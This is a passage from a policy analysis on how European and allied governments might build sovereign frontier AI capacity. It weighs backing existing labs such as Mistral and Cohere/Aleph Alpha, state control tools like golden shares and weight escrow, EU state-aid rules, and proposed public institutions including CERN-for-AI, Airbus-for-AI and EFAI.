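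The case for building on an existing lab is stronger when the budget is smaller, and budget may matter more than reputation. Leicht expects his project to produce a first model a few months behind the frontier within months of its first clusters opening. If so, it would overtake Mistral almost at once, and Mistral's head start would matter very little. But that forecast assumes half a trillion dollars and a team of star recruits. A new lab with one or two billion euros would have neither, and could easily spend its first two years catching up to where Mistral is today.

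### Two American precedents for paying private firms

Supporters of existing companies can point to two US government programmes that got new technology quickly by paying firms to develop it. One supplied the International Space Station and the other produced Covid vaccines.

In 2006, NASA needed to replace the cargo flights of the Space Shuttle, which was due to retire. It normally designed spacecraft itself and paid contractors whatever they spent plus a fee. This time it offered companies fixed payments for reaching milestones, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight, and left them to raise the rest of the money. It chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. When Kistler failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended their agreement, having paid the company about $32 million, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences.

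In December 2008, NASA signed delivery contracts worth $3.5 billion with SpaceX and Orbital, before either company's new rocket had flown. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013. NASA had paid them roughly $700 million for development, and the companies put in more than that themselves. SpaceX spent around $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, which NASA estimated, using its cost model, would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's usual methods.

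Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 and backed six main vaccine candidates based on three technologies. The government paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, so it would have had to discard the doses of any vaccine that failed. It also promised to buy the vaccines that worked. Pfizer took no development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, conditional on authorisation. Moderna received both development money and an order. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began. Two of the other four candidates never won authorisation in the United States.

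NASA and the vaccine programme both backed some firms without a record of success. When NASA selected SpaceX, the company had never put anything into orbit and its only launch had failed. Moderna had never brought a product to market. This weakens Leicht's objection a little, because an unproven company can still be a good choice. But both programmes protected themselves by backing several firms. NASA could replace Kistler when it failed, while France could not replace Mistral in the same way.

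The programmes also had fixed targets. The space station needed roughly the same supplies in 2012 as in 2010, so a late capsule was still useful, unlike a late frontier model. Success was easy to recognise, because cargo deliveries could be confirmed and vaccine makers had to prove their results in large randomised trials. AI benchmarks are easier to game, although private tests help. Much of the science already existed. Space agencies had been flying cargo to stations since the 1970s, and researchers had spent years studying mRNA and earlier coronaviruses. The basic methods of training large models are also well known, but the leading labs keep their latest improvements secret.

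Laye proposed a Warp Speed programme for the American labs in July 2025. The government would set clear definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, strengthen security against foreign spies and fund a few ambitious projects. He was certain that this would produce AI able to speed up research tenfold within a year. The United States already has several leading companies to coordinate, whereas a middle power would be trying to create one.

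A guaranteed customer is the easiest condition for a government to reproduce. NASA bought cargo flights because it needed them and had few other ways to get them. A ministry that needs a model can download a better one than Mistral's for free, so a purchase contract would have to require a European-trained model, and the state would have to accept some loss of quality. Because the best models keep improving, the state might pay in full only if the model, on the day of delivery, was no more than six months behind the best public one on private tests. Mistral's investors would then bear much of the risk of falling short and would presumably want a higher price in return.

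## How can a state keep control of a company it backs?

A private lab can take public money and then stop doing what the state wanted. It may change its business, sell itself abroad, raise its prices, run out of money, or use its position to influence the rules it has to follow. The first two have happened with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that German politicians once presented as the country's answer to OpenAI. The German government now plans to take a one-euro stake in Cohere, the Canadian company that is taking over Aleph Alpha.

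### The company changes its business

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple researcher, founded Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach in 2019 to build general-purpose models in Europe. In early 2023 the company reported that its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's much bigger GPT-3 on common tests, though GPT-3 was nearly three years old. That November it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. Much of this was research money and promised orders. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Aleph Alpha's venture funding at only about $126 million. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the company's 2023 revenue as less than €1 million.

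In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest models. Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps ministries and firms use AI. It still trains small models, including Kolibri, which it released in October 2026 for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). The company is therefore a plausible supplier for a public-service model, but a government that had relied on it to reach the frontier would have had to start again.

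A state usually protects itself by paying the company by milestone, as NASA did in its cargo programme. The contract describes each result, names an independent tester, and sets a date and a payment. If the company fails the test, the state can allow more time, pay less or stop.

Milestones limit what the state loses, but they can't make a company carry on. They also go out of date quickly. A target based on parameter count or a public test score may mean little two years later, and a company can meet it with a model that nobody wants. Comparing the model with the best public model on private tests reduces this problem.

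A government could also require a company that leaves the field to hand over its model weights, training code and data. This makes more sense than requiring it to repay its grant, because a start-up that has just given up its main product is unlikely to have the cash.

### The company is sold or moves abroad

On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), an announcement from the Schwarz Group's technology arm, Schwarz Digits, promised €500 million for Cohere's next funding round. It described the money as "structured financing", which can mean loans or convertible debt as well as ordinary shares. The new company would run its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service. Schwarz, already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, would be the combined company's lead investor and one of its main suppliers.

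The talks took longer than some participants had hoped. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newspaper Handelsblatt, said in July that the parties still disagreed about how many employees Cohere would take on, who would lead the company and what protective rights the German government would get. The parties signed a final agreement on 16 September. Under it, Cohere would keep its name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Weinbach would become chief research officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer would become chief operating officer.

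Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (BetaKit, 2026) cites a source who said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. The combined company was reportedly valued at $20 billion.

The deal had apparently not closed by late November. On 29 October Cohere was still in the final steps of the purchase, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). On 26 November, Knauth's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026) described the merger as agreed but did not say it was complete. The September agreement still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to finish by the end of the year.

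| Backer | Money | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government | Up to C$1.6 billion for shares, paid in stages | Cohere stays incorporated and headquartered in Canada, creates at least 1,000 technical jobs and commits at least C$1.7 billion to computing there by 2030, and reports regularly on progress |
| German government | One euro, with a larger stake under review | Special governance rights; commitments on jobs, research and investment in Germany |
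| Schwarz Group | €500 million in structured financing | Lead investor; STACKIT provides the technical base |

The Canadian prime minister's office (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, lists detailed commitments about where Cohere must be, but none covers control of its models, including intellectual property and weights. Cohere could stay in Toronto, hire its thousand people and still give a foreign company an exclusive licence to its best future model. Cohere (2026) has promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", and Berlin's special rights may deal with this. But the commitments the German digital ministry has described also concern jobs, research and investment.

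The two governments' aims may also conflict. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, notes that Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition that nobody has tested. Ottawa requires Cohere to remain Canadian, so a strict reading of the act could exclude it from the European public contracts that made the merger attractive, even if it employs many people in Heidelberg.

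**Equity and board seats.** A state that buys shares gets votes in proportion, a claim on the profits and sometimes a seat on the board. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports a C$36 billion valuation for Cohere, at which C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.4 per cent of the company. Cohere has more than sixty other investors. Under Canada's federal company law, major changes generally need two-thirds of the votes, so a shareholder needs over a third to block one alone. In Germany and Britain, it takes about a quarter. A board seat is useful mainly because the director hears about a planned sale early. But the director has one vote and generally owes loyalty to the company, even when the government that chose them would prefer something else.

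A **golden share** gives a state control that doesn't depend on how much it invests. The company writes the state's veto into its articles, and the veto can cover a sale, a move abroad or a transfer of the model weights. Berlin's one-euro stake looks like an attempt to get something similar.

A golden share, which lets a government veto certain company decisions, can be powerful. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Within three months, the threat of using it had helped keep a plant in Illinois processing steel. That example would worry an AI lab's investors, because politicians may use a veto officially meant for national security to protect local jobs. A veto also can only block decisions, so a government can use one to stop Cohere from closing its Heidelberg office but not to make good researchers want to work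 there.

EU law also limits golden shares. Since 2002 the EU's Court of Justice has struck down many of them for discouraging investors from other member states. It accepted Belgium's veto rights over its gas network because they covered only named strategic assets, had strict deadlines and allowed the company to appeal to a court. A golden share in an AI lab would be legally safer if it followed this model.

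**Investment screening** lets a state control who buys a company without owning shares in it. A buyer tells the government about a planned purchase, officials examine it, and ministers approve it, attach conditions or block it. When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, Britain had no screening law aimed at such deals. Since 2022, anyone buying more than 25 per cent of a company in certain AI fields has had to notify the British government first. Germany can review purchases by companies from outside the EU, which may help explain how its government got special rights for one euro.

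Screening applies only when someone buys something the law covers, so it can miss cases like Microsoft's mass hiring of Inflection staff. Ministers are also reluctant to block a buyer from an allied country, particularly if the company needs the money.

A state can require security clearance before a company handles secret work. It vets the company's staff, inspects its buildings and limits what foreign owners can see. This protects sensitive projects even if the company is later sold. But vetting takes months and can exclude foreign researchers, whom most labs depend on. A lab might therefore seek clearance only for a small team that adapts models for defence.

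### The company raises its price

A supplier gains power over a customer as leaving becomes harder. Suppose a ministry pays €20 million a year for a model, and switching would cost €30 million in new software, testing and training. Over a three-year contract, the supplier can raise its price by almost €10 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. If the ministry cuts the switching cost to €6 million, that limit drops to €2 million a year.

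A state can keep some control through its purchase contracts, which can include a maximum price, an option to renew on the same terms, and a right to the supplier's latest model. If a contract omits the right to the latest model, the supplier could keep the price fixed but leave the ministry on an old version. A small lab with rising costs may go bankrupt trying to honour a very tight price cap.

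A licence to the weights gives the state much more independence. The company delivers a copy that the state may run on its own machines, adapt and pass to a contractor without further permission. Developers of closed models will resist or charge heavily, because a leaked copy could destroy their business. Deutscher describes Cohere's Command models as open source, so a licence would matter mostly for whatever Cohere keeps private in future.

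The alternative is escrow, in which an independent agent holds the copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. It takes several steps:

1. The company deposits the encrypted weights, the code needed to run them and instructions for an outside engineer.
2. The contract lists the events that release them, such as a long interruption of service, an unapproved sale or a price above the cap.
3. Engineers load the deposit onto public machines and check that it gives the same answers as the live service.
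4. The company replaces the deposit each time it releases a model.

The third step is easy to skip but probably the most important, because a missing file could make the whole deposit useless. At one byte per parameter, a copy of a model the size of Mistral's Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running it still requires suitable chips.

A deposited model also starts going out of date at once, and the state would need the training code, the data and some of the original staff to build a successor. A second copy of the weights gives spies another target.

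For most public services, negotiators seem better off spending their time securing a tested copy of the model and a price cap than a seat on the board.

### The company goes bankrupt

Cohere's revenue reached $240 million last year, according to Deutscher, so its reported $20 billion valuation is more than eighty times its annual revenue. Investors clearly expect rapid growth. If they change their minds, a lab with a large computing bill can run out of cash within months.

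A state can buy the chips itself and lend or lease them to the lab. Because the state still owns them, it can take them back if the lab fails, and creditors can't sell them. If the state pays the lab's computing bill instead, the money can produce a model but leaves the government with no chips. In December 2024, for example, the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, and Cohere planned to use an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. But chips lose value fast, and if the state owns them, the public bears that loss even if the lab does well.

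A right to take over operations, often called a step-in right, would let the state keep the service running. If the company misses an agreed level of service, the state gives notice and the company has a fixed period to recover. If it doesn't, the state appoints another operator, which gets access to the weights, systems and key contracts. The company takes back control once it has solved the problem, or the state arranges a sale. Insolvency law in some countries can cancel clauses triggered by bankruptcy itself, so a service failure is a safer trigger.

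Britain took a more drastic step with OneWeb, a satellite company that went bankrupt in 2020. The government and the Indian company Bharti each put in $500 million to buy it. When OneWeb later merged with the French operator Eutelsat, Britain kept a special share with security rights. The rescue preserved a working business, but an AI lab would be harder to preserve because it depends more on its staff. Competitors would make offers to its researchers within days, and a step-in right doesn't let the state make them stay. The contract could set aside money for retention bonuses, which are cheap compared with training a replacement team.

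EU governments have less freedom to rescue the same company repeatedly, because EU rules normally allow a company to receive rescue or restructuring aid only once in ten years.

### The company shapes the policy that governs it

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued against strict rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned for lighter rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves. The final law still imposed binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models.

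The companies had argued partly that Europe needed independent labs. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, several members of the European Parliament felt misled. The companies may still have been right that the rules would hurt small European developers.

A government can reduce this kind of influence by separating the ministry that funds the company from the body that regulates it, and by publishing records of their meetings with the company. These measures are less effective when the state is also a shareholder. At the announcement in October, Canada's prime minister Mark Carney said, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". Regulators may find it awkward to fine a company after a speech like that, even if nobody asks them to be lenient.

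The political economist Leevi Saari sees a more fundamental problem than lobbying, which he calls an "inversion of conditionality". Traditionally, a state attaches conditions to the money it gives companies. In Saari's account of EU policy, private financiers whose help the state needs can now set conditions for the state. Europe gains some independence from foreign powers but gives up some of its freedom to make political choices at home.

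Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, applies this to the €200 billion that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced for AI in February 2025. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of it on the explicit condition that Europe simplify its rules. Warso thinks much of the public €50 billion came from existing programmes, and asks whether some of the private money was coming to Europe anyway. Venture investors put about $17.5 billion into the continent's AI companies in 2025, up from just over $10 billion the year before. If investors would have come regardless, the Commission gained very little by offering them influence over its rules.

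One view is that a state without frontier capacity has to accept investors' conditions if it wants a lab at all. The state lacks the researchers and know-how, and a company that dislikes its terms can raise money elsewhere or move.

The Cohere deal only partly supports this. BetaKit reported that Cohere was seeking $2–3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers. The C$1.6 billion is about $1.2 billion, or roughly 40 to 60 per cent of that. An investor providing about half of a funding round has considerable leverage, and Ottawa did get conditions, but it apparently used that leverage to secure jobs and investment, which are easier to explain to voters than a deposited copy of the weights.

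The German government also had leverage, despite offering almost no money. According to Handelsblatt, Cohere may have been especially interested in Schwarz's investment and the chance of winning the German state as an anchor customer. A government therefore has the most leverage before it signs a large contract or approves a merger. Saari's argument is more convincing for investment pledges spread across a continent, where no single official can withhold what investors want, than for a company asking one government for money.

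### What the law allows a government to give one company

A German minister has less freedom to choose a national champion than a Canadian minister because EU law generally prohibits aid that gives selected companies an advantage and could distort trade between member states. A government that wants to give such aid must notify the European Commission and wait for approval, unless an exemption applies. If it pays without the required approval and the Commission later finds the aid incompatible with EU rules, the company must repay it with interest.

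Governments have four main ways to support a lab within these rules:

- **Investing on market terms.** If the state buys shares on the same terms as private investors who are risking substantial sums, the investment normally doesn't count as aid. Ottawa's purchase was of this general type, alongside Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz. The Commission would ask whether a private investor would have paid the same price, and a promise of local jobs would not help justify a higher one.
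- **Research grants below set limits.** The limits adopted in 2023 allow up to €25 million per company and project for experimental development, €35 million for industrial research and €55 million for fundamental research, without prior approval. The state can pay only part of the cost of the first two. At Leicht's prices, €25 million buys about 300 chips.
- **Joint European projects.** Several member states can fund an important project together if its benefits spread beyond the companies they pay. In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion from seven countries for cloud computing. This permits much larger sums, but preparation can take years.
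- **EU money.** Grants that the Commission manages itself don't count as state aid, because no member state controls them. This makes prizes of EuroHPC computing time legally simpler than a national subsidy.

Purchase contracts have separate rules. A central government department in the EU must normally open contracts above about €140,000 to competition, and paying well above the market price can count as state aid. The department may negotiate with a single supplier if no other can do the work for technical reasons, but this is hard to show when dozens of companies sell language models. It can also claim an exception for essential security interests, which suits purchases for an intelligence agency better than purchases for schools.

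Research contracts give a government more legal room to support a company's research. In pre-commercial procurement, an agency pays several companies to develop competing solutions, drops some after each stage and leaves a later large order open to competition. But the government can't promise any of these companies the anchor contract that would attract investors. SPRIND has run earlier competitions this way.

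Britain replaced the EU's subsidy rules with a lighter system. Public bodies judge for themselves whether a subsidy meets a list of legal principles. Before granting the largest subsidies, they must ask the competition authority for advice, but they can ignore it. Competitors can challenge a subsidy in a tribunal. The UK's Sovereign AI Fund can avoid most of these rules by investing on market terms.

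Canada has no general equivalent of EU state-aid control, so Ottawa didn't need a subsidy regulator's permission to invest in Cohere. Canadian auditors can examine the investment afterwards. Canada's trade agreements restrict favouritism in many public contracts, and world trade rules on subsidies apply mainly to goods.

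## What is the case for a new institution?

A government that founds its own lab can use the founding documents to rule out a foreign sale and guarantee its access to the model weights, so it needs neither a golden share nor a licence. This spares it most of the bargaining that Ottawa and Berlin went through with Cohere. But it has to build an organisation from nothing while other labs keep improving their models.

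### Why start again?

Supporters of a new institution usually start by arguing that the existing labs are poor options. Mistral is well behind the leading labs, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. A government that wants to match the leading labs therefore loses little by passing over the ones it could back. But this argument only holds if the budget is very large, since a new lab with less money would first have to catch up with Mistral.

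Joint funding is a better reason to create a new institution. A Polish or Italian finance minister who helps pay for Mistral's data centre is largely paying for jobs and tax revenue in France. Tan and colleagues argue that middle powers have enough talent and money between them, but that their companies and public labs compete for the same markets, grants and prestige, and won't combine unless governments step in. The Cohere deal fits this account, since nearly all the government money comes from Canada, where the company has its main headquarters.

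Many supporters also think that public money should buy public ownership. In Leicht's plan, treasuries carry the early risk and own the lab, and later sell part of it to European investors. As owners, the treasuries would bear any losses, but the plan would prevent a repeat of Silo AI's sale to AMD.

Tan and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that private companies will build too little and charge too much, because one person's use of a model doesn't leave less of it for others and the benefits spread well beyond the developer's customers. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told the New York Times in 2021 that the company had first sought public funding and found no interest. The argument is convincing for open models with published training data, which are hard to make money from, but much less so for frontier models in general, because investors are currently putting hundreds of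 billions of dollars into them.

A new mission might also attract people whom an existing company can't. By January 2026, thirty leading researchers had backed the European project that became EFAI, according to an internal document described in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). This is weak evidence, because backing a project is much easier than leaving a job for it. Britain's AI Safety Institute is better evidence. The government announced its predecessor, a taskforce, in April 2023 and had turned it into an institute by November. The institute recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at salaries of up to about £145,000, a small fraction of what the labs pay. But it tests other developers' models, which takes far fewer people than training one, and it could offer recruits access to those models that few other employers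 could.

Finally, some research may have no commercial sponsor. The International Center for Future Generations argues that a non-profit can try unusual approaches because it is not under pressure to "release or perish", and can hand successful projects to companies once private investors are ready to pay. But fewer areas lack private funding than this argument suggests. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 listed reinforcement learning, AI agents, robotics and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) among the European lab's likely priorities. Private investors already fund all of these. In 2026 AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, raised about a billion dollars for world models, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence in London raised about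 as much for reinforcement learning. The argument is stronger for research into how models reach their answers, or for methods that a lab intends to publish in full.

### CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed European design. It develops the €30–35 billion institute that Juijn and colleagues proposed earlier. The institute would study how to make AI understandable and reliable, scale up the best methods into large general-purpose models, build applications for problems such as climate change, and work on hardware.

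Some of the new institution's researchers would belong to permanent in-house teams, which can keep sensitive work secure and exchange results every day. The rest would stay in universities and companies, and programme directors would pay them for particular projects.

The role of programme director comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now called DARPA) that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA has hardly any laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers for a few years, gives each a budget and a lot of freedom, and expects them to choose which outside teams to fund and drop those that make no progress. In an AI institute, a director might pay a university in Zurich and a company in Munich to test a new training method on small models. If the method worked, the in-house team would try it on a large model.

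This is a sensible way to find ideas, but it can easily spread money too thinly. Each director will want computing time for outside partners, and each member state will notice how much its own universities receive. If fifty teams share the chips, none of them can do a large training run. Petropoulos and colleagues see this danger. They criticise the EU's existing AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics access to supercomputers, for lacking scale and concentration. The institute could guard against this by reserving a fixed share of its computing power, perhaps two-thirds, for the in-house teams.

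Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two independent expert boards, one for the institute's mission and one for scaling and deployment, would give advice and report publicly. Founding members would come from the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. If all of them joined, the board of representatives would have 33 members. A board of that size would have to move away from consensus decisions, as the International Center for Future Generations wants Europe's frontier lab to do.

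For the legal form, Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that the member states' governments create by regulation and run with outside partners. They think it would combine public accountability with the flexibility of a start-up. The EU's supercomputing network, EuroHPC, is a Joint Undertaking, but it was slow to start. The Commission proposed it in January 2018 and governments approved it that September, but it only began managing its own affairs in September 2020. Joint Undertakings also normally employ people under EU staff rules, and the most senior grade of EU official earns roughly €300,000 a year, while Leicht expects to pay senior researchers $5–8 million. An institute on EU pay could hire good academics and people who care deeply about its mission, but it would lose many others unless governments exempted it from the staff rules.

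### How well does the comparison with CERN work?

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is an obvious model because it has kept many governments working together for seventy years. Eleven states set up a provisional council in February 1952, and the treaty came into force in September 1954. The first accelerator started in 1957 and produced an important result the following year. The discovery that won CERN researchers their first Nobel Prize came in 1983.

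Five years from agreement to first machine was a good pace for a new international laboratory, but it would be very slow for an AI lab. xAI went from its founding to a near-frontier model in 17 months, and the model was obsolete within a year.

CERN is easier to govern than an AI institute would be because its goals change slowly. An accelerator stays useful for decades, and the one that CERN opened in 1959 still feeds particles into its newest machine. Members can agree on a plan, pay in proportion to their national income and wait for results. An AI institute would have to reconsider its plans every few months and replace most of its chips within about five years.

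CERN also faces little competition for staff. No company offers particle physicists tens of millions to do the same work elsewhere, and thousands of the scientists who use its machines are paid by their own universities. Governments fund CERN because nobody else would, and it has no customers to keep, so a discovery that comes two years late leaves no hospital or ministry without a service.

The biggest difference is that CERN's treaty requires it to publish its work and stay out of military research. These rules helped former enemies cooperate in the 1950s, but a programme meant to protect its members from being cut off may want to keep its best methods secret and share them with their armed forces. CERN is therefore a good model for open research into a different approach to AI, but not for a lab that has to match Anthropic.

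Even friendly governments can take a long time to agree on where to put a joint institution. CERN's provisional council chose Geneva within a few months. But in the 1970s, governments argued for about two years over whether to build JET, a European fusion experiment, in Britain, Germany or elsewhere, and the design team nearly broke up. Such a delay would seriously set back an AI lab.

### Airbus for AI

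Tan and colleagues want their Public AI Company to have products and customers. It would train base models, which each country's national entity (a company or public lab) would adapt. It would also pool chips and expertise and sell everything under one brand through a single programming interface.

The shared company would start by offering existing open models instead of training a frontier model. It would build up customers and data, and help to launch a new model from a public project such as Switzerland's. Tan and colleagues point out that the world already has plenty of good free models, so a $2 billion training run is a poor way to find out whether anyone wants to buy from a public AI company.

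This partly answers the objection that public labs have no products or revenue, because the company could start selling within months. But many cloud providers already sell access to open models, and competition keeps their prices low. The company would need another way to attract customers. Tan and colleagues suggest treating the national entities somewhat like water or electricity companies. Each would get preferential access to public data and computing power, and would have to serve everyone in return.

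Finding users may be harder than training the model. Tan and colleagues cite figures showing that in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market. They also complain that public labs across Europe and Asia produce models that hardly anyone uses. Governments could promise to buy from the new company, which would at least guarantee it some income.

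### What made Airbus succeed

Airbus needed decades of patience. France and West Germany agreed to build the A300 airliner in May 1969, after Britain had pulled out, and founded the consortium in December 1970. The aircraft entered service in 1974. For about sixteen months in 1976 and early 1977, Airbus won no new orders. It broke into the American market by lending four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines for six months, and Eastern ordered 23 in 1978. Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

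Governments kept funding Airbus through the bad years, mostly with launch aid. A state lends the company much of the cost of developing an aircraft, and the company repays it with a fee on each one sold. If the aircraft fails, the state loses money. This works because a successful design can sell for decades. Airbus delivered its first A320 in 1988 and still makes updated versions.

An AI lab would struggle to repay a loan like this, because a model may have only a few months before a better one appears. If a government lent $1 billion in return for 5 per cent of sales, a company with Cohere's revenue of $240 million a year would repay $12 million annually and need more than eighty years. A loan tied to all the lab's future models would suit AI better than one tied to a single model, but the lab would still have to grow enormously to repay it.

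Airlines also had a reason to want Airbus to survive, because they pay less when they can choose between suppliers, and they had no free alternative to buying aircraft. State-owned carriers such as Air France could place early orders without harming their business much, because the A300 was a good aircraft. A ministry obliged to buy a second-rate AI model would be worse off than Air France was.

Tan and colleagues describe how Airbus divided the work, with France doing avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. This gave every government something to show voters, and engineers could specify exactly how a wing should meet a fuselage years before building either. Even so, wiring made in Germany for the A380 didn't fit during assembly in France, partly because the two sites used incompatible versions of the same design software. Fixing the problem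 took about two years.

AI development is harder to divide among countries. They can separately collect text in their own languages, test models and adapt them, but pretraining is much easier with one team on one large cluster. That team keeps changing the data and the design as experimental results come in, so a government responsible for the data would have to keep up with frequent changes. Tan and colleagues would let the division of work develop according to what each member does best. This is wise, but it means that some governments may pay for years without getting an important part of the project.

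Airbus's success also brought retaliation. In 2019, after a fifteen-year dispute over launch aid, the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. Airbus could survive that because it was already established, but a new AI lab would be vulnerable to American retaliation from its first day because it would depend on American chips.

### Leicht's company

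Leicht adopts Airbus's public ownership but rejects its division of work by country. He proposes a company with a small group of very powerful founders and, below them, a structure like that of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Governments would first recruit the founders, who would be eminent researchers from the member countries, by promising them money and independence. Many of these researchers now work in the United States. Researchers judge a project largely by its leaders' taste in research and their freedom to act on it, so the founders would then persuade others to join. The teams absorbed from existing firms would work under the founders.

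Each participating government would appoint what Leicht calls a "project czar", a senior politician or official of about ministerial rank who believes in the project. The czar would have a team of policy specialists modelled on Britain's AI taskforce. The czar and the team would handle all communication between the government and the company, telling researchers when the government can't accept part of a plan and warning ministers when they are obstructing the project. They would have no role in the technical work.

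This is a clever attempt to stop ministers from interfering with research, but its success depends on the number of envoys. The company would deal with three if the EU appointed one alongside Canada's and Australia's, but 29 if every EU country wanted its own. Any of them could push for a data centre in their own country. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access to the models without getting full votes, which would help limit the number of envoys.

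Private-sector pay would help the lab recruit, but ministers would have to defend it in parliament long before the lab had produced anything. The budget for the seven founders is nearly $90 million each per year, about 250 times what the highest grade of EU official earns. Leicht would spread the company over several cities, which makes recruitment easier and gives more countries some of the benefits. However, researchers who work closely together usually prefer to share a building.

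Leicht's timetable looks optimistic. He expects work to begin immediately on rented clusters and on public supercomputers taken from their current academic users. He points to Germany, which built terminals for imported gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But Germany acted alone, in an emergency, with proven technology and without negotiating over who would own the result. A coalition would have to agree on votes, sites and money before it hired its first founder, and every month of talks would put the project further behind.

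The early customers would be the members' governments and companies with high security needs. Leicht admits that pushing other businesses to use the models would be disastrous if the models were poor, because it would force firms to work with worse tools. This is one reason he opposes a cheaper compromise. He accuses the European Commission of repeatedly weakening good ideas until they are no longer ambitious, citing its frontier AI initiative as an example.

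### The European Future AI Initiative

The initiative he criticised in June launched in December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators, together with the Commission.

| | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Leicht's company | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | EU and EEA states, with partners such as Britain and Canada | Governments behind about four labs | The EU, Canada and Australia | Seven EU states, with the Commission |
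| **Legal form** | EU Joint Undertaking | Open: merger, cooperative or federation | Company owned largely by treasuries | Non-profit, as a consortium of states |
| **Research** | In-house teams, and outside teams chosen by programme directors | Shared pretraining; national labs adapt the models | One company, absorbing existing teams | One dedicated lab |
| **Money** | €30–35 billion over three years | Open | About $500 billion over four years | Over €1 billion to start, plus computing time |
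| **Main product** | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Models adapted and run by national entities | A frontier model | Open research and new start-ups |

The European Frontier AI Initiative described in reports from early 2026 is almost certainly the same project as the European Future AI Initiative, the lab launched in December. France, Germany and the Commission backed both, and both plans describe a public-private, non-profit lab that would do research too early-stage for investors and help to create start-ups.

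The three announced it in November 2025 and planned to launch it in late March 2026. In February, Bertuzzi reported that they had not decided on funding, a location or a leader. It launched on 2 December, eight months late. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations, about a year and a half after the announcement.

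**Legal form and governance.** EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of organisation that at least three EU states can set up with the Commission's approval. The Commission has promised to speed up the process. In an EDIC, an assembly of members takes the main decisions and a director runs the organisation. Companies can join, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission normally has no vote but can veto decisions about work that central EU programmes fund.

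These rules give the states firm control over the organisation, though they may not lead to quick decisions. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

The founders promise more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. Schwarz is also the lead investor in the enlarged Cohere, so it is backing both an existing lab and a new one, and its cloud business could gain from either.

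The private money comes to €160 million a year. That would pay for fewer than sixty people at the average Leicht budgets for technical staff, or more than five hundred at €300,000 each, including taxes and overheads. EFAI therefore has to attract researchers who will accept much less than an American lab would pay them. An EDIC has more freedom to set pay than a Joint Undertaking, since it largely follows the employment law of the country where it is based and doesn't have to use EU pay grades.

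The participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Paperjam's *IA* reports that they still have to settle how much each will contribute. An equal split would be about 1,600 chips each. Several clusters in different countries are much less useful for one large training run than a single cluster of the same total size. Germany's Jupiter also has Nvidia chips while Finland's LUMI has AMD ones, so engineers would have to make their software work well on both.

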